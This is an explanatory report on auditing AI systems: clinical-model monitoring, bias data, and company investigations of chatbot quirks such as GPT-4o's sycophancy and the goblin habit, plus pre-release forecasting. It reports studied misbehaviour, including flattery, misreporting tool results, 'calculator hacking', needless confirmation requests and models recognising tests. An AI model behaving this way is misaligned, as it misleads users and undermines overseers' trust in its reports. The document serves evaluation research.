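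Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data. One approach sets a stricter threshold for each look, so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. Another, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, keeps a running total of the evidence. To watch for a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 12%, the hospital adds 0.18 for each missed case and subtracts 0.022 for each case the model catches, never letting the total fall below zero. At a 10% miss rate the total tends to fall, and at 12% it tends to rise by about 0.2 for every 100 cases.

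If the alarm is set at 4 and the hospital sees 100 cases a month, the chart will detect the rise after about 15 months on average, with a false alarm roughly once in 20 years. Comparing this with the three-year test overstates the chart's advantage, because much of the time saved comes from comparing one group with a fixed standard of 10% instead of with another group whose rate is also uncertain. A sequential test mainly lets the hospital act early when a difference turns out to be large.

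Hospitals can also pool their results. Ten hospitals with 100 cases a month each would reach 3,840 in under four months. Pooling works well if the model fails in the same way everywhere, but it can hide a problem at a single site. If nine of these hospitals miss 10% of cases and the tenth misses 30%, the pooled miss rate is 12%, which looks like a slight problem everywhere rather than a serious one at the tenth hospital. Results for the first Epic model differed so much between sites that chance explained almost none of the variation. Any pooled figure should therefore come with the figure for each hospital.

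### Recording race and sex

All these comparisons depend on records of each person's group, but some organisations avoid collecting data on race, hoping that a system cannot discriminate without it. The health-cost algorithm did not use race and was still biased. Obermeyer and colleagues could establish this only because patients had reported their race to the hospital.

Leaving race out of a model can cause bias. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a risk score that relied on family medical history, which was less fully reported for Black participants. The version without race underestimated their risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the people it placed in the top half for risk, compared with 74.4% in a version that used race. Whether a model should use race is a separate and more contested question, but an auditor needs data on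 race either way.

Without group records, an organisation may also assume that a general improvement has narrowed the gaps between groups. *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* tested a better way of identifying medically frail adults in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The new method raised the share of frail Black adults identified from 26.2% to 41.9%, but it also raised the share for white adults from 39.1% to 53.4%, so the gap narrowed only from 12.8 to 11.5 percentage points. The gap between Hispanic and white adults did not narrow.

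Collecting such data carries serious risks. Records of race or nationality can leak, and an agency that holds them for audits may later use them to decide whom to investigate. People who fear this may refuse to answer, which leaves gaps in the data. In Wong and colleagues' study, race was unknown for 8% of visits at one health system. If the patients in those visits differ from the rest, comparisons between groups will be wrong by an amount nobody can calculate.

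An organisation can reduce the risk by storing group records apart from the model and letting only an audit team link the two. Auditors often don't need individual records. The four health systems in the Epic study each ran the same analysis on their own patients and shared only the results, and Amsterdam did something similar for the journalists who examined its welfare model. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues still expect privacy rules and separate data stores to limit how far developers can track people's health after they use an AI product.

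Asking only a sample of people for their race or sex would also protect privacy, and a sample of about a thousand was enough to expose the bias in the cost target. But a sample of that size would probably fail to detect the difference between a 10% and a 12% miss rate. An organisation that collects less personal information will therefore find only the larger inequities, or find the smaller ones later.

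## Company investigations of chatbot quirks

An outcome audit starts from a measure already chosen, such as missed cases of sepsis. Investigators don't know what to measure for a quirk until somebody notices it, and finding the cause usually takes training records that only the developer has. The most detailed accounts of how quirks arise therefore come from developers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published two, one about flattery and one about goblins.

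### Training by reward

Both quirks involve a stage of training called reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. Developers first take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of good replies, written by people or by other models. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes replies to prompts, reward signals score each reply, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. One signal may measure whether a reply is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The developer decides how much weight each signal gets.

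This procedure reinforces any trait that correlates with high scores. If flattering replies score slightly better than frank ones, flattery becomes more common, even if nobody meant to reward it.

### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The chatbot also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

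OpenAI had several kinds of check in place before a release:

- Offline evaluations run a model on fixed sets of prompts that cover maths, coding, personality and general usefulness.
- In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced testers talk to the model at length and judge how it comes across.
- Safety evaluations deal mostly with harm that a malicious user might do, but also cover answers about suicide and health. The most advanced models get further tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons.
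- Small A/B tests track users' ratings, preferences and habits.

The offline results generally looked good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. But no check in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it, and some of the company's researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release process did not yet include their work. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

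The spot checks found signs of a problem, but accounts differ on how much they revealed. According to OpenAI, some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had identified the problem before the launch, and giving that team a veto would have mattered more than better tests.

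OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and now calls this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

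### How several good changes can make a bad one

The update combined changes to memory and the use of feedback with more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

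Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If one change shifts 15% of the weight from the main signal to users' ratings, the frank reply still wins, by 0.67 to 0.63. If a second change raises the ratings' weight to 30%, the flattering reply wins, by 0.66 to 0.64. Testing either change alone would not reveal the problem, because the flattering reply wins only when ratings carry more than 25% of the weight.

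OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and its account reports no experiment that retrained the model without the new signal. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) also gives reason not to blame users' preferences for sycophancy in general. It measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three tests. After fine-tuning on example replies, but before preference training, the models' scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

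These findings are compatible with OpenAI's account. If a signal "had been holding sycophancy in check", the tendency was already there, and the thumbs data could have let it emerge without creating it. But the findings suggest that removing one reward would not be enough to stop a model from flattering users.

The A/B test may have been right about what users liked. The loudest complaints came from users the *Times* describes as OpenAI's most vocal, who may not have been typical. Most people might have kept preferring the flattering version's individual replies while it gave them worse advice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published before its full account, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer A/B test would have helped only if OpenAI had measured something other than approval and return visits.

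The rollback was also less complete than it sounded. OpenAI told users that they now had a version with "more balanced" responses, but chief executive Sam Altman had posted that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the late-March version that OpenAI had just restored. The company kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. In March, Altman and other executives had already received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The broader problem therefore went uncorrected for longer than the two days it took to recognise the April fault.

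### What changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results are good and the only evidence of a fault is testers' judgement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

The clearest evidence of an effect comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the report on testing that accompanied its next major model in August. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. It also measured the result in two ways, which gives a rare chance to compare a fixed test with real use:

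| Measurement | Fall in sycophancy from GPT-4o to GPT-5's main chat model |
| --- | --- |
| Score on a fixed set of messages | 64% (from 0.145 to 0.052) |
| Prevalence in real conversations, free users | 69% |
| Prevalence in real conversations, paying users | 75% |

Once OpenAI knew what to measure, the fixed test was a fairly good guide to flattery in early use. The match is only rough, because the real-use figures were preliminary and the table compares a score with a prevalence. If the scoring method used in training resembled the one used in the tests, GPT-5 may also have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scorer recognises, and the tests would miss the rest.

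Stanford psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media, a non-profit, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Some users found the new model cold, so OpenAI made it warmer. The company's notice, quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, said internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, so OpenAI was evidently using the new check. The poster was already complaining that "Great question!" had started appearing in replies where it did not belong.

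None of this shows whether testers' unease has ever stopped a launch. The commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and that a linked memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

The value of the promise to listen to testers also depends on how good their judgement is, and one correct warning is little evidence of that. If testers feel that half of all updates are slightly off, and most of those turn out well, a rule that blocks every such update would mostly block good ones, and people would soon ignore it. OpenAI could measure the testers' judgement by recording their verdict before each release and comparing it with the complaints that follow.

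### The goblins

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins did much less damage, but OpenAI traced it more thoroughly. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

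This did not seem alarming at the time. After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, mentions of the creatures increased, and Gizmodo reported that some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation". OpenAI looked again and found that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

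If a million responses contained 300 mentions, Nerdy would account for 25,000 of the responses and 200 of the mentions, or one mention in every 125 responses. The other 975,000 responses would contain 100 mentions, or one in every 9,750. The rate of mentions was therefore about 78 times as high under Nerdy as elsewhere.

Nerdy's system prompt described a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which could explain some of the mentions of goblins. But the word seemed to become more common with each new model, so OpenAI suspected that training was a cause.

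### From a word to a reward

The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare replies the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. They checked how each reward signal had scored replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and replies containing neither word. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score replies with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

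OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If the signal had been neutral and the datasets independent, a result that lopsided would occur about 1% of the time. The percentage is a share of datasets, so it does not measure how large the advantage was.

The comparison also does not prove that the signal favoured the words themselves. Replies that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the signal may have rewarded that playfulness instead. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same reply and scoring it again would show whether the word itself affected the score. The distinction hardly matters for the model's habits, though, because training reinforces the whole reply, including any mention of goblins.

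A reward for Nerdy replies does not explain why the word "goblin" also appeared in replies to people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the word appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, so the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy prompt even though OpenAI had applied the reward only there. In the imagined example, if the Nerdy rate had tripled to one in 125, the rate elsewhere would also have roughly tripled, to one in 9,750.

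Reusing the model's own output could then strengthen the quirk. Developers often fine-tune a model on replies that an earlier one wrote. If some rewarded replies contain goblins, the next model is trained on them as examples of good writing and produces more. Predictive policing has the same kind of feedback loop, with crime records in place of training data. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing goblins and gremlins, and also an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so someone still had to read the examples to identify the quirk.

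OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, after which mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions. Such instructions are a weak remedy, since the GPT-5 system card notes that they affect a model's output less than further training does.

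### A laboratory test of the spread

The goblin case prompted an independent experiment. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt and then tested them under others. They did the same for three other behaviours, using 15 training prompts in all. They hypothesised that a habit spreads further when the training prompt produces behaviour close to the model's default. To test this, they measured how far each prompt shifted the model's internal activity from its usual state. Habits learned under prompts that caused larger shifts tended to stay more confined to those prompts (the correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other).

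The habit of mentioning goblins spread widely to other prompts when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". One model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and in 39.4% under other prompts. When the training prompt was "Playful Mentor", which sounds a lot like Nerdy, the habit stayed fairly narrow, with a gap of about 62 percentage points between the training prompt and the others.

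That result doesn't fit easily with OpenAI's account, in which a playful personality spread into everything else. There are at least two possible explanations. One is that Zhao and colleagues taught the habit directly through examples, in much smaller models, while OpenAI rewarded it. Another is that OpenAI's models go through many rounds of training, and Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training can make later habits spread more widely. The experiment supports the idea that a habit can spread beyond the conditions in which a model learned it, but it doesn't confirm that this happened the way OpenAI describes.

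As a precaution, a developer could also penalise changes to the model's default behaviour during training, without knowing which quirk to expect. When the researchers did this, goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the habit remained under the training prompt.

### When the fault is outside the model

A comparable account from Anthropic has nothing to do with rewards. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, the company explains why users of its coding tool had been complaining for weeks that the Claude models had become worse. It traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the models:

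| Change | Introduced | Undone | Why Anthropic missed the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less reasoning by default, to make replies faster | 4 March | 7 April | Tests showed only slightly lower intelligence, and the company judged the speed worth it |
| Deleting old reasoning after an hour's idleness, with a bug that went on deleting it at every later turn | 26 March | 10 April | The bug needed an idle session, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff |
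| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | Weeks of testing found no decline, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop |

The changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problem. The bug had also passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. To trace the drop caused by the third change, the company removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each.

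Staff had been using a different build of the tool than customers had, a mismatch like the one between image formats in the Toronto kidney trial. Anthropic now plans to have more employees use the public version, to run a broad set of tests for every change to the system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

| | GPT-4o flattery | Goblins | Claude Code |
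| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First to notice | OpenAI's expert testers, before release | Users who found the model overfamiliar, and one safety researcher | Users |
| Missing measure | A test for sycophancy | Word counts compared across models and personalities | Broader tests, run on the version customers had |
| Time taken | Two days after release to recognise the fault | About four months from the first count to the cause | Four days to five weeks to undo each change |

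How fast a company responded depended largely on how annoying the fault was. The flattery affected ordinary conversations all at once and provoked public ridicule. A single mention of a goblin could be charming, and although the first measurement found a large relative rise, it gave nobody a reason to hurry. The delay still mattered because the habit reached another model's training data in the meantime. Counting words by personality in November would have added only one column to an analysis OpenAI was already running, and it might have shown, before GPT-5.5 began training, that the habit was concentrated in certain personalities.

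People noticed the problem first in every case, but their reports were imprecise. "Overfamiliar", "slightly off" and "less intelligent" describe an experience, and staff needed internal records each time to find the cause.

### What the companies left out

A good case report can establish the mechanism behind a quirk. OpenAI presented evidence that a reward favoured creature words, and that the habit of using them grew alongside that reward both with and without the Nerdy prompt. No outsider could have assembled that much evidence. Other developers can now check their own personality rewards for the same fault.

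Published accounts are a poor basis for estimating how common such quirks are, because companies decide which investigations to publish. All three accounts followed public complaints and describe faults whose causes the company believed it had found. Companies are much less likely to write up a quirk that users never noticed or that staff could not explain. The timing of publication may also reflect outside attention. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a remark about the goblin instruction in Codex that the academic Ethan Mollick made on 28 April 2026, the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

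Companies also choose what to include in their accounts. OpenAI's account of the flattery does not mention the Slack channel or the evidence that the restored version was sycophantic too. Journalists reported both after interviewing more than 40 current and former employees. No comparable investigation exists for the goblins, which were less embarrassing for OpenAI.

To measure how often a quirk occurs, a company needs a sample of conversations chosen without regard to complaints. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an Anthropic study that used such a sample of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

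## Conversation records: forecasts and slow effects

Measuring how often a chatbot behaves in a certain way requires a large sample of conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so companies avoid having staff read the conversations and use language models for most of the reading. A company can also forecast how a new model will behave by having it continue old conversations, then check the forecast after release.

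### Counting without reading

*Clio* (2024) introduced an Anthropic tool of the same name for studying conversation records, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. According to the paper, the tool first records several attributes of each conversation. It counts some directly, such as the number of turns, while a language model writes others, such as a short description of the topic. A clustering program then groups conversations with similar descriptions, and a model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary for it.

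*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how outsiders might extract private information from such summaries, describes the safeguards. The first model has instructions to leave names and other identifying details out of its descriptions. The tool then drops groups of few conversations, for example fewer than 50. Finally, another model scores each summary for privacy, from 1 (includes names or places) to 5 (only general details).

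Someone also has to check how accurately the tool sorts conversations. *Clio* reports that Anthropic's researchers ran it on artificial conversations with known topics, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Accuracy may be lower on real conversations, which are probably less tidy. An audit of the tool's output on 5,000 conversations found no group that revealed private data.

Outside researchers ran into this problem in 2026, when Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each study about 250,000 conversations using their own questions. A model answered each question for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. A badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and nobody can read the conversations to catch the mistake. Anthropic's staff deal with this by revising their questions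 over several weeks. The outside groups practised on a public collection of chats, where they could compare the model's answers with the text. But people use chatbots more casually in that collection, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on Anthropic's data.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used conversation records to test directly whether evidence from before a release predicts behaviour after it. The researchers work at OpenAI, and their method has five steps:

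1. **Sample.** They choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. **Forecast.** The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions that a grading model will use to recognise each one. The share of replies that the grader marks is the forecast.
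5. **Check.** After release, the same grader marks real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

For example, a user might have asked for a cover letter, received a draft and asked for a shorter one. The new model would receive both requests and the old model's draft, then write the shorter version, which the user would never see.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive versions of GPT-5. Software had removed account identifiers and identifying details, and all the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, eleven involving harmful content, such as harassment, and nine involving conduct such as misreporting what a tool had done. They forecast the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, and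 those for GPT-5.4 without having seen the outcomes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already tested new models on difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests covered nine of the 20 categories, so there are 27 changes to compare over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of these 13 changes (92%), while the difficult prompts did so for seven (54%).

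Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed the prompts in that category, so they could not predict any change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. Using a test that no model fails is a real weakness, but the simulation's lead in the other categories is only two cases.

Across all 20 categories and three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 times.

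The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others are always rare. GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true in 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in fewer than five. A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 would also have got this pattern right. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast.

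In the formal comparison, the simulation did no better overall than assuming unchanged rates (p = 0.66). Its forecast was closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Developers don't know before a release which categories will change, so those who relied on the simulation would catch more of the large changes but also expect some that never happened.

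The following rates, per 100,000 replies, include two of its best forecasts and three of its worst:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misreporting or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
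| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is a quirk that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation but behaves as though it had searched the web, so a user may believe that the answer comes from something the model looked up. The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, and it implied a fall when the rate tripled.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can discover something new. Williams and colleagues simulated the release of GPT-5.1 in retrospect, and their automated audit found this behaviour, which nobody had been looking for when the model came out. They know of no other new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, so the audit has succeeded on only one new behaviour, and a fairly common one. Because the audit looked only for misbehaviour, it might well have missed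 the goblins, though comparing word counts in the old and new replies could have found them.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with what the model had actually done. The users' messages were of the same kind in both, so any large difference had to come from the replay. Differences between the replay and real use accounted for most of the biggest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

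The trouble arose partly because the researchers didn't generate replies with the same software that runs ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected. Tools are a harder problem because a web search returns different pages a month later, and letting an unreleased model edit real files could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

In a separate experiment, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judging model then had to tell a real ending from a simulated one. At first it chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a store of past tool results. The large errors may therefore be fixable, but testing this will take another round of forecasts.

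### When the forecasts were made

The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and looked at the outcomes the next day. The main analysis uses the new forecasts, which were therefore blind to the outcomes but relied on an improvement made after the release.

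The March forecasts, the only ones finished before release, did not significantly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 against unchanged rates and 0.13 against the difficult prompts). The April forecasts clearly beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.006), but the researchers then found errors in their comparison figures, and correcting them weakened that result to p = 0.047. Because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, they say nobody should treat this result as confirmation.

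Because the researchers froze the April forecasts, they could not adjust them to fit the answers. Few developers publish forecasts that anyone could later prove wrong, and OpenAI's record already indicates how far to trust its next set. On present evidence, a forecast that some behaviour will triple is a good reason to investigate before release, but a low forecast is a weak reason to skip the investigation.

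### Whether a model recognises the test

Because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

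The classifications seemed to depend mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so the researchers also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while working. Statements that it was in an alignment test appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about how somebody might be overseeing or grading it appeared in 62% to 76% of cases in those tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on every measure.

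The method's clearest advantage over conventional tests is that the replayed messages came from real users, so they contain few clues that reveal a test. The search of the model's reasoning would miss cases where the model recognised a test but did not write that it had.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built a public alternative, WildChat, by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their chats. WildChat contains a million conversations, all from 2023 and 2024.

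Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat dataset with each of three GPT-5 models to forecast how often each model would misbehave. On average, these forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

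Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five models and found where public conversations are a poor substitute for real usage data. WildChat conversations led GPT-5.1 to hack calculators at about the rate seen in real use. But for six behaviours linked to tools and longer tasks, including calculator hacking, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Outsiders also cannot see a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misleading conduct only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. This suggests that old and simple conversations limit outsiders' predictions more than missing reasoning does.

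Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, counting how often GPT-5.4 found anything wrong with a reply. Petri, the automated auditing tool, had scored 11 of these models in staged scenarios about dangers such as deception, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order. They suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults such as invented facts.

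### Why replay misses slow-moving inequities

None of the 20 categories measures unequal treatment, and adding one would be difficult because the grader judges one reply at a time. Suppose a chatbot tends to advise men to ask for a salary of $62,000 and women with the same job and experience to ask for $60,000. Each reply is reasonable advice. The difference appears only when somebody compares many replies by the user's sex, and the company has removed the account details that might have helped to identify the user's sex. Some users mention their sex or background in the conversation, but they may not be typical of their group.

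A developer could replay the conversations with only the user's stated sex changed, as in Demir and colleagues' pairs of prompts, and compare the replies. This would show whether a single piece of advice differs by sex, but not the resulting inequity in pay, which also depends on whether people follow the advice and how each later rise builds on the first salary.

Removing account identifiers also breaks the link between one person's conversations. If someone asks a chatbot for an occasional opinion in January and consults it about every decision by June, those chats appear unrelated in the records. Replaying more of each conversation would not restore that link. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that simulating several turns instead of one did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, but those forecasts concerned faults that a grader can see in one reply.

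The sample leaves out many of the places where an inequity is most likely to develop. It excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, which organisations buy for their staff, and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. The forecast would therefore include no data from an employer that ranks job applicants through the API. Anthropic made similar exclusions when it opened its records to outside researchers.

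A forecast made at release may not hold for long, even for the behaviours it tracks. In many categories, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. A developer would need to keep counting after step five to tell a steady rise from these swings.

### Conversations in which users cede judgement

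Gradual effects on users are somewhat easier to look for, because a single conversation can contain signs of a longer process. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) searched Anthropic's records for conversations in which people might be handing their judgement over to Claude. They defined three dangers: a person might come to believe something false, replace their own moral judgement with Claude's, or let Claude make a personal decision that does not reflect their values. In one group of conversations, users asked what to write to a romantic interest, sent Claude's wording nearly unchanged and came back for the next message.

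The researchers studied 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model then rated each danger as none, mild, moderate or severe. The ratings describe the potential for harm, since researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what the user values or does next.

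A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The severe forms of the other two dangers were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software.

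The count of severe cases depends heavily on the model that rates the conversations. When one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, the model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is good enough to compare subjects, but the severe cases are only about 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of 1.5 million. If the model wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, and a check on 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate that low. The first filter lowers the count, because it discarded about 12% of the moderate and severe cases in a separate check. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

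To look for a trend, they examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones. The share with a moderate or severe danger rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise began soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole cause. A shift toward more personal subjects cannot fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. The group of users who leave ratings may also have changed. If better models give fewer plainly wrong answers, fewer people will complain about errors, and conversations about personal troubles will make up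 a larger share of the ratings even if they are no more common. The records are not enough to separate these explanations, so the trend is a reason to investigate but only weak evidence that Claude was making users more dependent.

Conversations with a moderate or severe danger received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, much as users had preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o. Approval was well below average when users said they regretted something they had done on Claude's advice, but above average when they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings are therefore of some use in detecting harm that users recognise, but they may reward a model for harm that users don't recognise.

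The study's only evidence about users' lives outside the conversation is what they typed. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some reported ending relationships or confronting people because of it. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that did not reflect their values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, and some later wrote, "It wasn't me." The researchers regard these figures as a lower bound, because most people who regret a message will not return to the same chat to say so. Some of the reports may also be untrue, or the sorter may have misclassified them. The study shows that such cases probably occur, but not how many people are harmed or whether they would have done the same without Claude.

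### A four-week trial

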